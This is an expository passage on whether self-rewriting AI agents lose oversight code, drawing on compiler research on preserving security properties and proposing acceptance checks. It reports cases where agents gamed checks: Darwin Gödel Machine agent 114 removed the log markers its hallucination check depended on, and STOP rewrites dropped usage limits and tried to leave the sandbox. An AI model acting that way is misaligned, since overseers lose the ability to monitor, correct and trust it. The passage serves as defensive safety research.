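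The machine would keep the log if the utility function deducted, say, 1 unit for every unlogged payment. People could also withhold its reward whenever log entries stopped arriving. If the axioms described that arrangement, removing the log would lower the expected reward. But the machine would then have a reason to produce whatever kept the reward coming, which might be an inaccurate log that took fewer resources to produce and still satisfied the auditors.

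In one respect, a Gödel machine is more cautious than an optimiser that relies on tests, because it makes only changes that it can prove are improvements. If the manager's refusals prevent losses that count in the utility function, the machine can't drop the approval step just because 1,000 sample invoices happened to be small. It would have to prove that its expected utility would be higher without the manager. Requiring proof therefore solves the toy agent's sampling problem, but it doesn't protect a log that nobody included in the utility function.

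Real systems have neither protection by default. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) considered it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system are beneficial, so they had their self-modifying agent rely on benchmark scores instead.

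## What AI systems that rewrite code have done

We know of no documented case in which an AI system rewrote its own code purely for speed, passed a check that its output was unchanged, and lost oversight code in the process. The best known of several partial cases comes from the Darwin Gödel Machine, where Zhang and colleagues saw an agent remove log markers that its own evaluation relied on.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites itself

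The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one coding agent, which has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The agent's language model never changes, so the system can improve only by changing the program around it. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
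2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at coding tasks and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks and, if it can still edit code, 50 more. The most promising agents go on to a total of 200.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source software, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The new features included a tool that edits part of a file instead of overwriting it all, and a routine that makes several attempts and has a model choose the best.

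The score influences which agents become parents, but the archive keeps every agent that runs and can still edit code, whatever its score. A version that lost a log would therefore stay even if the loss saved nothing, so logs can be lost more easily than the argument about self-optimising AI assumes. However, the parents use their logs to decide what to change next, so a version with poor logs would probably have worse descendants. Zhang and colleagues monitored the agents' code changes and found no evidence of harmful behaviour.

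### The experiment on invented tool use

In a separate run, Zhang and colleagues tried to get the system to fix a fault in its language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In very long conversations, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without using the tool. In one example, it reported that six tests had passed when it hadn't run any.

To detect imitated tool calls, the agent's code put special markers in its log whenever a tool really ran. A function then searched for these markers in the model's ordinary text, where they would appear only if the model was imitating a call.

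Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks. On each task, it earned one point if it didn't invent any tool use, and a second if it also used tools every time it called the model. Its final score was the average over the three tasks.

Agent 96, one of two agents that stood out from the 150 rounds, scored 1.67, the average an agent would get with 2 points on two tasks and 1 on the third. Its ancestors had first improved the logging of tool calls so that the code could tell real calls from invented ones. Later versions tried several remedies, such as deleting a call from the text if the tool hadn't run. Zhang and colleagues considered this a partial but honest solution.

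Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after two modifications, but it hadn't solved the problem. It had stopped writing the markers, despite instructions not to change them. The model then presumably had no markers to copy, so the checking function detected nothing wrong.

In the code change that Zhang and colleagues printed, the agent's new code still records the name, input and result of every tool call, but under ordinary labels. A comment in the code calls this a "structured format instead of text markers". The change disabled the automatic check but kept nearly all the information, so somebody reading the log could still see which tools had run. The old code also made an entry for every reply to a tool result, while the new code skips replies that contain no text.

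A reviewer might well have approved this edit as tidying, because it looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know that a check depends on the markers. The agent may not have known either. Zhang and colleagues hid the checking functions from the agents during self-modification because they had found that agents gamed the score more often when they could see those functions, though they gave no rates. Agent 114 shows that hiding the functions isn't enough, since a change can raise the score whether or not anyone intended it to.

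### Gaming a score and saving time

Agent 114 gamed a measure, a behaviour Zhang and colleagues call objective hacking, when it removed the markers. This wasn't output-preserving optimisation, because the markers determined the score in this experiment and removing them raised it. The score didn't include speed or cost. The argument about self-optimising AI depends on oversight code having no effect on the checked outputs, like a password wipe that a compiler deletes because nothing reads the zeros.

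People would notice the loss of a safety property more easily when it comes from gaming, which often produces a conspicuous gain, such as a perfect score after two modifications. *Infinity Machine* describes a system that holds a self-modification for review if its gain exceeds a set threshold, and such a rule might have caught agent 114. It probably wouldn't catch a rewrite that dropped a log, returned the same answers and ran 1% faster.

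The experiment is good evidence for one part of the argument, because a working self-improving system could edit its own logging code, and an instruction to leave part of that code alone didn't protect it. But this was one agent in one run, with a model from 2024, so we can't estimate how often this happens. The experiment also shows that selection can improve logging, since the ancestors of agent 96 improved theirs when better logs helped them score.

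### An early precedent

In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 repeatedly rewrite a short program whose job was to improve other programs. The program had written limits on how often it could call the model and the scoring function. When nothing enforced these limits, most of the early rewrites respected them, but the system selected rewrites that ignored them because those scored better. Rewrites also often left out the written limits, giving "simplification" as the reason.

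In a separate test, 42 of 10,000 rewrites by GPT-4 tried to run code outside its sandbox, usually with a comment that this was for efficiency. Zelikman and colleagues counted proposed rewrites, so the figure doesn't show whether selection would have kept them. Selection did favour the rewrites that ignored the limits, but because they used more computation to get better results, not because they got the same results with less computation.

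### Faster code for training and running models

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is much more like a compiler. Its language models propose changes to a program to improve an algorithm (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). A person supplies the starting program, the instructions and an evaluator that scores each new version. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only top-ranked correct programs go back into the pool from which the system draws its next attempts. The system therefore accepts programs based on correctness and a score, both of which cover only what the person put into the evaluator.

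Google has used AlphaEvolve to speed up the code behind Gemini, its family of language models. Google Cloud reports that AlphaEvolve made an important Gemini kernel, a small program that does heavy arithmetic on a chip, 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. It also sped up another kernel, FlashAttention, by up to 32.5%. Google DeepMind (2025) notes that AlphaEvolve did this in low-level instructions that compilers have usually already optimised heavily.

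None of these accounts reports a lost safety property, but the code probably had few to lose. A kernel that multiplies tables of numbers doesn't normally write an audit log or request approval. Google DeepMind also describes experts adding the improvements to their codebase, so people handled at least some of the changes.

Crouse, in *Google DeepMind’s AlphaEvolve Trains Itself to Create Advanced Algorithms*, reports that AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in a future Google AI chip. This resembles dead store elimination, and here too the bits are unnecessary only with respect to whatever the engineers checked.

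The acceptance check in *Kernel-Smith* (2026) matches the argument even more closely. It scores each new kernel on compilation, correctness and speedup, using a fixed program as the reference. Applying such a system to an agent's main loop instead of a kernel would test the argument directly.

An optimiser that scores code only on correctness and speed could add timing leaks to encryption code, as compilers have done. The risk is probably lower in the work on homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with data it can't read, because that computer normally has no access to the secret key.

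*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes an attempt to use AlphaEvolve to improve an oversight tool called a probe, which is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity. In a typical project, the measures that AlphaEvolve was not optimising lagged behind the ones that it was, and the researchers had to find out why before they ran it for longer. They advise other users to track such extra measures. The lag isn't evidence that the optimiser destroyed anything, because a measure can lag without getting worse.

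*The Research Loop*, a website that summarised Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), describes a similar task that Anthropic uses to test Claude. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026.

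We can't tell from those figures whether the faster code had lost anything. A rewrite could drop the record of the training run and still pass if the checks look only at how well the trained model performs, but not if they also compare the files that the program writes.

Large speed-ups also weaken the objection that removing a log saves too little time to matter, because an optimiser gains more by removing the log as the rest of the program gets faster. Suppose a training program takes 1,000 seconds and spends 10 of them writing records. Removing the records at first saves only 1% of the running time. To become 52 times as fast, the program has to finish in about 19 seconds, and writing the same records would take up more than half of that.

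### Agents that can edit their own overseer

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* describes SICA, an agent whose developers let it modify its own tools, sub-agents and oversight mechanisms. Its changes could therefore remove oversight code. A second language model, the overseer, checks what the agent is doing every 30 seconds by default. The overseer can send the agent a message or, in serious cases, cancel its work.

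They also rewarded savings. For each version they calculated a utility, and the best version so far wrote the next one:

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 s)

The score lies between 0 and 1, and cost and time are measured per problem and capped at $10 and 300 seconds. If the overseer costs 20 cents per problem, removing it would raise U by 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.005, the same as raising the benchmark score by one percentage point. This creates a small incentive to remove it. The developers used only 50 questions from SWE-bench, so that part of the score could change by several points by chance.

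Over 15 rounds, the share of SWE-bench questions solved rose from 17% to 51%, with a peak of 53%. The average cost per problem fell from $1.91 to $1.70, though one version in between cost $2.70, and the average time fell from 130 to about 115 seconds. The developers' table lists accuracy, cost, time and token use for each version, but not whether the overseer was still running or how often it stepped in, so we can't tell whether any version weakened the overseer.

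SICA also had an incentive to keep its overseer, which interrupts agents that are stuck in a loop. An agent that runs out of time loses half its utility, so a version without the overseer might well have scored worse. Removing an audit log that nobody reads during the task would not lower the score in this way.

Later systems allow changes to more of the program, or even to the evaluation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes hyperagents, which combine the agent that solves tasks and the agent that rewrites it in a single editable program. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) reports that a system called RQGM lets its evaluator change between stages of the search. A later evaluator could therefore fail to measure a property that an earlier one measured.

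In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, Zhou (2026) lets a fixed model rewrite its prompts, tools, memory and hooks. Hooks are pieces of code that run automatically at set points, so they are a natural place for monitoring. The model judges each rewrite mainly by its reward in text-based games, and Zhou keeps the evaluation outside the agent's control. This protects the score from tampering, but it wouldn't reveal a missing hook that had no effect on the game. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) describes AIDE², which keeps a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation. Hiding the evaluation makes it harder to game, but it still wouldn't reveal a loss of monitoring that had no effect on the score.

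Self-rewriting is also no longer limited to research prototypes. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* notes that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes a substantial part of its own later versions, although people review the changes. The paper's experiments also showed that self-improving agents can learn from tampered tests to omit a security check from the code they write, and that they often still omit it after further training on clean tests. Because an attacker caused this omission, the result isn't evidence that ordinary optimisation would remove security checks.

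### How closely the cases fit

| Case | Could the system edit oversight code? | Did a rewrite have to give equivalent results? | Did savings count? | Did it lose any oversight? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, tool-use run | Yes | No, it needed a good score | No | Yes, markers that the score relied on |
| Self-Taught Optimizer | Yes, its usage limits | No, it needed a good score | No | Yes, limits in some rewrites |
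| AlphaEvolve on Gemini kernels | Probably none to edit | Yes, as far as the evaluator checked | Yes | None reported |
| Kernel-Smith | Probably none to edit | Yes | Yes | None reported |
| Anthropic's speed-up task | Unclear | It had to pass correctness checks | Yes | Unknown |
| SICA | Yes | No, it needed a good score | Yes | Unknown |

No system in the table clearly meets all three conditions in the middle columns. The systems that had to save time and give equivalent results worked mostly on arithmetic, while the systems with oversight code that could be lost were optimising for a score. The experiment in which language models rewrote permission checks for efficiency comes closer than any of these, though its tests also covered authorisation.

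The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that such losses are rare, because few developers seem to have looked for them. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), which describes another self-improving coding agent, acknowledges that its developers ran no dedicated safety audits of the agents the system produced. A team that records only scores and costs wouldn't notice if a log disappeared.

Researchers could easily give an agent like SICA an audit log that has no effect on its score, let it rewrite itself many times, and count the versions that still keep the log. Repeating the runs with cost and time left out of the score would show how many of the losses came from trying to reduce them and how many from careless editing.

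## How to make an optimiser keep a property

An optimiser reliably keeps a property only if it is required to preserve it. `memset_explicit` and the proposed LLVM intrinsics impose this requirement for single operations. Researchers have developed three broader methods. A programmer can make the program's output depend on the protection, a compiler's developers can prove that the compiler always preserves the property, or a separate tool can check each compiled program.

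### Making an output depend on the protection

A compiler must keep a program's outputs and whatever it needs to produce them. *Secure Optimization Through Opaque Observations*, by Vu, Cohen and colleagues, uses this rule to save a password wipe by adding one line after it:

```c
memset(secret, 0, sizeof(secret));
__builtin_io(__builtin_observe_mem(secret));
```

The inner operation reads the buffer, and the outer one counts as an output that uses the result. This wouldn't be enough by itself, because the optimiser could work out that the buffer holds zeros, pass on a zero and delete the `memset`. The read is therefore opaque. The compiler may know which values an opaque operation uses and whether it reads memory, but it may not work out the result. The wipe then survives for these reasons:

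1. The compiler must keep the output.
2. The output uses the result of the read, so the compiler must keep the read.
3. The read must receive the values that the source program would have given it, which are zeros.
4. Something now reads the zeros, so the `memset` is no longer a dead store.

The compiler deletes both added operations in the last stage of compilation, so neither adds an instruction of its own. Vu and colleagues call such a sequence an opaque chain. A chain breaks if the compiler can show that an opaque value doesn't affect the result. For example, if a chain subtracts the value from itself, the result is always zero, so the compiler could use zero instead and delete everything before it in the chain.

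Opaque values can also keep operations in order. Some encryption code hides a secret by combining it with a random mask using XOR, which cancels out when applied twice. Let the secret be 1010 and the mask 0110, so the program stores 1100. To replace the mask with 0011, the program should add the new mask before removing the old one:

| Order | First result | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| Add the new mask, then remove the old one | 1111 | 1001 |
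| Remove the old mask, then add the new one | 1010, the secret itself | 1001 |

Both orders give the same answer, so a compiler may choose either, but an attacker who measures the chip's power use might learn the secret if the compiler chooses the second. If the programmer makes the first result opaque, the compiler has to calculate it as written.

The method also protects checks that never fail in an accepted run. Attackers can physically disturb a smart card so that it skips instructions. One defence adds 1 to a counter after every statement and later checks the total. In an undisturbed run the total is always right, so an optimiser deletes the check. If the counter is opaque, the compiler can't determine the total in advance and has to keep both the additions and the check.

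Vu and colleagues added the method to LLVM and tested it on 31 small programs with 616 observations at six optimisation settings. Every observed value reached the machine code correctly. They then applied it to wiping, masking, step counters, duplicated loop counters and constant-time selection, partly checking the results by hand.

The protected programs ran 1.2 to 12.6 times as fast as the same programs with optimisation turned off, with a harmonic mean of 2.8. Compilation usually took less than 10% longer than ordinary optimised compilation, but 13% to 70% longer for programs with step counters. The team didn't compare these running times with those of optimised programs that had lost their protections, so the figures don't show how much the protections slowed the programs.

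The programmer still has to mark every value that matters. The proof also assumes a program without undefined behaviour, so it doesn't cover overflow checks that compilers delete because the overflow would be undefined. The method also can't reliably stop the compiler from adding branches. One selection function multiplied a number by a secret bit. The compiler inferred that the bit could only be 0 or 1, so it branched on the bit, even though the programmer had made another value in the calculation opaque. A small rewrite fixed that function, but Vu and colleagues knew of no general solution.

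### Proving that a compiler preserves constant time

Compiler developers can spare programmers this work by proving that every pass keeps constant-time code constant-time. *Secure compilation of side-channel countermeasures* (Barthe, Grégoire and Laporte, 2018) gives a general method for such proofs.

One approach is to attach a list of leaks to each run of a program. For constant time, the list records the result of every branch and the address of every memory access. A program is constant-time if any two runs that differ only in their secrets produce the same list.

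It might seem enough to require the compiled program to produce the same list as its source. But most optimisations would fail that test. Suppose a program reads the first entry of a public table twice, and an optimiser removes the second read:

| Program | Leaks with key A | Leaks with key B | Constant-time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | entry 1, entry 1 | entry 1, entry 1 | Yes |
| Optimised to one read | entry 1 | entry 1 | Yes |
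| Compiled with a branch on the key | entry 1, true | entry 1, false | No |

The second program's list differs from the source's, but it still doesn't depend on the key. The property only requires the lists from the two compiled runs to match each other.

The proof therefore follows four runs at once, two of the source program and two of the compiled one. It starts from an ordinary correctness proof, which already matches each compiled run with a source run. The developers add one relation between the two source states and another between the two compiled states. In the simplest version of the method, they then prove two facts:

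- Both relations hold at the start of any two runs that differ only in their secrets.
- If both relations hold and the two source runs leak the same thing at their next step, then so do the two compiled runs, and both relations still hold afterwards.

By induction, if the source runs have identical lists, so do the compiled runs. Barthe and colleagues used the proof assistant Coq to check the method and its application to several common optimisations. Developers of a verified compiler can reuse its correctness proof rather than start again.

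A proof that a compiler adds no leaks depends on how a leak is defined. Comparing two strings may look like a single operation in the source code, but a compiler may turn it into a loop that stops at the first difference, so the running time shows how much of a guessed password is right. The proof therefore has to start from a definition of what the source operation leaks.

Existing verified compilers mostly preserve constant time, which Barthe called perhaps surprising. Machine-checked proofs establish this for a slightly modified version of CompCert and for the compiler for Jasmin, a language for fast cryptographic code. Schneider and colleagues note that guarantees about the source should carry over to the machine code if the compiler is formally proven. GCC and LLVM, which have no such proof, introduced the leaks they found in HACL*.

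Researchers have extended the Jasmin compiler to overwrite the stack before a sensitive computation returns. This can clear copies of sensitive data that the compiler put there, which a programmer can't name in the source code. Others have used CompCert to prove limits on stack use and analyse the longest time a program can take to run.

The 2018 definition leaves out speculative execution, which *Preservation of Speculative Constant-time by Compilation* (Arranz Olmos, Barthe and colleagues, 2025) addresses. The method also assumes that a program always behaves the same way on the same input. *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers* (2025) deals with programs that may behave in several ways on the same input.

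The main drawback is the work of proving, which is manageable for a small compiler designed for proof. GCC and LLVM, however, have millions of lines of code and change constantly. A project that switches to CompCert also loses some of the optimisations that GCC and LLVM perform.

### A witness for each compilation

In Namjoshi and Tabajara's method, the compiler produces a witness with each optimised program. The witness is a formula that shows why the change is secure, and an independent checker tests it. They therefore don't have to prove anything about the compiler's own code.

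The property is written as an automaton, a simple machine that reads several runs side by side and enters a "fail" state if they violate the property. For a password wipe, the automaton reads two runs with different passwords and enters the "fail" state if their final memories differ.

The witness is a relation. It links each combined state of the automaton and two optimised runs to a combined state of the automaton and two source runs. The checker confirms that:

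1. The witness links the initial states.
2. From any linked states, every step of the optimised pair has a matching step of the source pair, with the same inputs, and the witness links the resulting states.
3. If a step of the optimised pair makes its automaton fail, the matching source step does too.

When all three hold, any violation in the optimised program corresponds to one that was already in the source. Namjoshi and Tabajara illustrate this with a program that the compiler simplifies:

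```c
// Source                         // Optimised
int x = read_secret_input();      int x = read_secret_input();
int y = 42;                       int y = 42;
int z = y - 41;                   int z = 1;
x = x * (z - 1);                  x = 0;
```

According to the witness, each variable has the same value in both programs at every line, y is 42 before the third line, z is 1 before the fourth, and x is 0 at the end. An SMT solver, a tool that tests logical formulas, can check these claims automatically.

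Two source runs both end with x equal to 0 because the program wipes the password stored there, so their automaton doesn't fail. If a compiler deletes that step, the optimised runs may end with x equal to 1111 and 2222, and the automaton for those runs fails. No relation can then satisfy the third condition, so the checker would reject any witness the compiler produced.

Witness checking is compatible with Deng and Namjoshi's proof that no checker can always decide whether a deletion is secure. The witness checker only tests the proof it is given, and it may reject a secure change that comes without a valid witness. Namjoshi and Tabajara left open whether every secure change has a witness.

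They built witnesses for constant folding (the simplification above), moving an instruction that two branches share, swapping instructions, loop peeling, spilling registers and a few other changes. Witnesses for successive passes can be combined into one for the whole series if they all concern the same property. Swapping two instructions is harder to justify if an attacker can observe both.

The only figures on the effort required concern ordinary correctness. A Coq proof that one conversion to SSA form is correct took about 10,000 lines, while a checker for witnesses took about 1,500, most of which other passes could reuse. Namjoshi and Tabajara didn't measure how long security checks take. A real compiler would need a notation for the properties and a rule for deciding whether a variable that the optimiser introduces counts as secret. The method works best within one IR, because translating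 to machine code changes what an attacker can see.

### Properties that hold whatever the surrounding code does

The methods so far treat the program as complete, but most programs run alongside libraries or plug-ins that somebody else wrote. Suppose a C module keeps a PIN in a private variable. No valid C code in another file can find the PIN, but machine code linked to the module can read it from memory.

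Secure compilation theory asks when a compiler preserves a property against any surrounding code. If the source program has the property alongside every possible piece of source code, the compiled program must have it alongside every possible piece of machine code. To prove this, a compiler's developers show that a machine-code attacker can achieve nothing that a source-code attacker couldn't. How closely the two attackers have to match depends on the class of property:

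| Class of property | What a source-code attacker must be able to reproduce |
|---|---|
| Safety properties, such as "no payment before its log entry" | Each beginning of a run, with a different attacker for each if necessary |
| All trace properties | Each complete run, again with a different attacker for each if necessary |
| Subset-closed hyperproperties, such as the usual form of noninterference | All the runs, with a single attacker |
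| All hyperproperties | Exactly the same set of runs, with a single attacker |

Each row sets a stricter requirement than the one above. Abate and colleagues also consider properties that compare several programs. Full abstraction, a well-known criterion of this kind, requires that if two programs behave the same whatever source code they are linked with, their compiled versions also behave the same whatever machine code they are linked with. Namjoshi and Tabajara call it elegant but too hard to check automatically after each compilation.

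To provide these guarantees, compilers have to add checks at the boundary between the program and other code, or use hardware that keeps the two apart. Barthe mentions work on capability machines, where code can access a piece of memory only if it has an unforgeable token for it.

Abate and colleagues also show how to work out what remains of a property when the compiled program can do something its source can't. CakeML, another verified compiler, allows compiled programs to run out of memory, which never happens in the source language. If the source guarantees that a log entry follows every payment, the compiled program guarantees only that an entry follows unless memory runs out first. If the source instead writes the entry before the payment, every payment is still logged, because stopping early can't produce an unlogged payment.

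### What an acceptance check should require

The acceptance check determines what a self-optimising AI's rewrites must preserve, so developers can protect oversight by adding it to the check. The first step is to make the check compare log entries and calls to outside services as well as results. In the toy agent that pays invoices, this comparison would reveal a missing audit log at the first payment.

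The developers then have to decide which differences matter. Log entries usually include the time, so a byte-for-byte comparison would reject almost every rewrite. Requiring the original order is also too strict. Suppose the agent handles two invoices at once, and each needs a log entry before its payment. Each entry comes before its own payment in six of the 24 possible orders of these four events, but a strict comparison would accept only one. Vu and colleagues faced the same problem in compilers and let programmers specify only the orderings that matter. Comparing messages still wouldn't reveal the loss of a rate limiter, or of an approval step that no test triggers.

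Tests should therefore make every monitor fire. For the toy agent, they need to include an invoice for $60,000 that the manager refuses and a burst of more than 60 payments a minute. Developers can test the check itself by deleting one monitor at a time from a copy of the agent and confirming that the check rejects each copy. Software engineers call this mutation testing and use it to find gaps in ordinary tests. For three monitors, it takes three extra runs of the test suite. The method doesn't help with a monitor that nobody listed, or with a rule that changes later, as in the experiment by Zhang, Wang and colleagues on permission checks.

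*Infinity Machine* and *From Proposal to Verified Effect* both proposed in 2026 to keep the oversight code where the optimiser can't edit it. This protects the monitors, but the optimiser can still remove the agent's calls to them. A bank can protect the call for approval by requiring the manager's signature, and something like an opaque chain can protect the call to the log in the same way. Suppose the log service returns a signed receipt for each entry, and the bank refuses any payment without one. The agent can't produce the signature itself, just as a compiler can't work out an opaque value, so a rewrite that drops the call stops the payments.

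This arrangement works whatever the rewritten code does, as secure compilation requires, provided the agent has no other way to pay and no access to the signing key. It doesn't show that the log entry is true, although the bank could at least check the amount and payee against the payment. It also adds a call to every payment, and the agent can't pay invoices while the log service is down.

The optimiser also shouldn't gain by removing oversight. The toy agent takes 2 seconds per step, plus an average of 0.06 seconds for approvals. If the score leaves out time spent in oversight code, deleting the approval step doesn't improve the score. But the optimiser could then move half a second of ordinary work into the oversight code and appear to take 1.5 seconds. It would be safer to add the same fixed 0.06 seconds to every version's time. This removes the reward for saving time on oversight, but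 the optimiser could still delete oversight carelessly, or gain by deleting a monitor that sometimes blocks actions that would have raised the agent's score on its task.

Finally, because small losses can accumulate, the check has to run after every rewrite and compare the result with the original version. Suppose each rewrite loses 1% of log entries and the developers require at least 95% of the original number. After five rewrites 95.1% remain, but the sixth fails the check because it leaves only 94.1%. Losses don't accumulate if every rewrite comes with an exact witness.

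Testing every version in full could be expensive when each of an agent's steps calls a language model, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues did not include that cost in the savings they reported. Comparing versions with the original also becomes awkward when people deliberately change the oversight, because someone then has to approve a new version to compare against.

### Properties that nobody listed

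The main objection to these methods is that nobody can list every property that matters. Namjoshi and Tabajara thought this was less of a problem for security than for correctness, because security properties are few and developers probably know them in advance. Their example is "Do not leak secret keys."

The history of compilers suggests that this is too optimistic. The three classes of loss that D'Silva and colleagues described in 2015 don't cover many of the bugs that Xu and colleagues later collected. The definition of constant time has also had to grow. One policy covered only branches, and the usual one adds memory addresses because attackers can exploit caches. Barthe and colleagues acknowledged that attacks through speculative execution could defeat even code that followed the usual policy. An AI agent's safeguards are probably more varied than an encryption library's, and fewer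 people have studied them.

One approach is to list the permitted kinds of change instead of the properties, since some changes are secure whatever the property. In one example from Namjoshi and Tabajara, both branches of an `if` begin by reading the same array entry, and the optimiser moves that read ahead of the `if`. Both versions read the same entries in the same order, so an attacker who sees only those reads learns the same from either. The witness that the change is secure therefore doesn't depend on which property someone wants to protect.

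A whitelist of such changes can therefore preserve a property that nobody thought of, but only if the property depends on what the developers assumed an observer could see. For an AI system, the whitelist might allow faster arithmetic in a function with no access to files or the network, and exclude any change to the agent's main loop.

A whitelist rules out some improvements. For compilers the loss can be small. When Yang and colleagues turned off dead store elimination, no test lost more than 2% of its speed. But a strict whitelist would also exclude the conversion to SSA form, on which most modern optimisation depends, unless a further step restored security afterwards. Self-improving agents would probably lose much more. SICA raised its benchmark score from 17% to as much as 53% by changing its own program freely, and a whitelist would forbid many such changes.

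The other approach is to have people or other models review each rewrite. A reviewer can notice that something useful has disappeared, even if nobody had listed it, and can ask why. This is already standard practice in some places. For example, people review the changes that Claude Code writes to its own program.

Review takes time, and reviewers miss things. At ten minutes each, reviewing 500 rewrites would take about 83 hours. A harmful change can look like tidying, as it did with agent 114 in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Even for short C programs, the two trained reviewers in *CISB-Bench* disagreed on 60 of the 429 cases.

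Suppose 1% of rewrites lose a safeguard and a reviewer catches 90% of those. Each rewrite then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing one unnoticed, and the chance that this happens at least once in 500 rewrites is:

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

A second, equally good reviewer whose mistakes were independent would reduce this to about 5%. Using models makes it easy to add a second review, but two models with similar training may well miss the same edits, and the second review would then help much less.

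The two replies work better together. If 450 of the 500 rewrites fit the whitelist, people have to review only the other 50, which takes a little over eight hours at the same pace. They could then spend longer on each one and compare it with the original. A separate tool would have to decide which rewrites fit, because an optimiser that deletes a log by mistake may also label the deletion harmless tidying.
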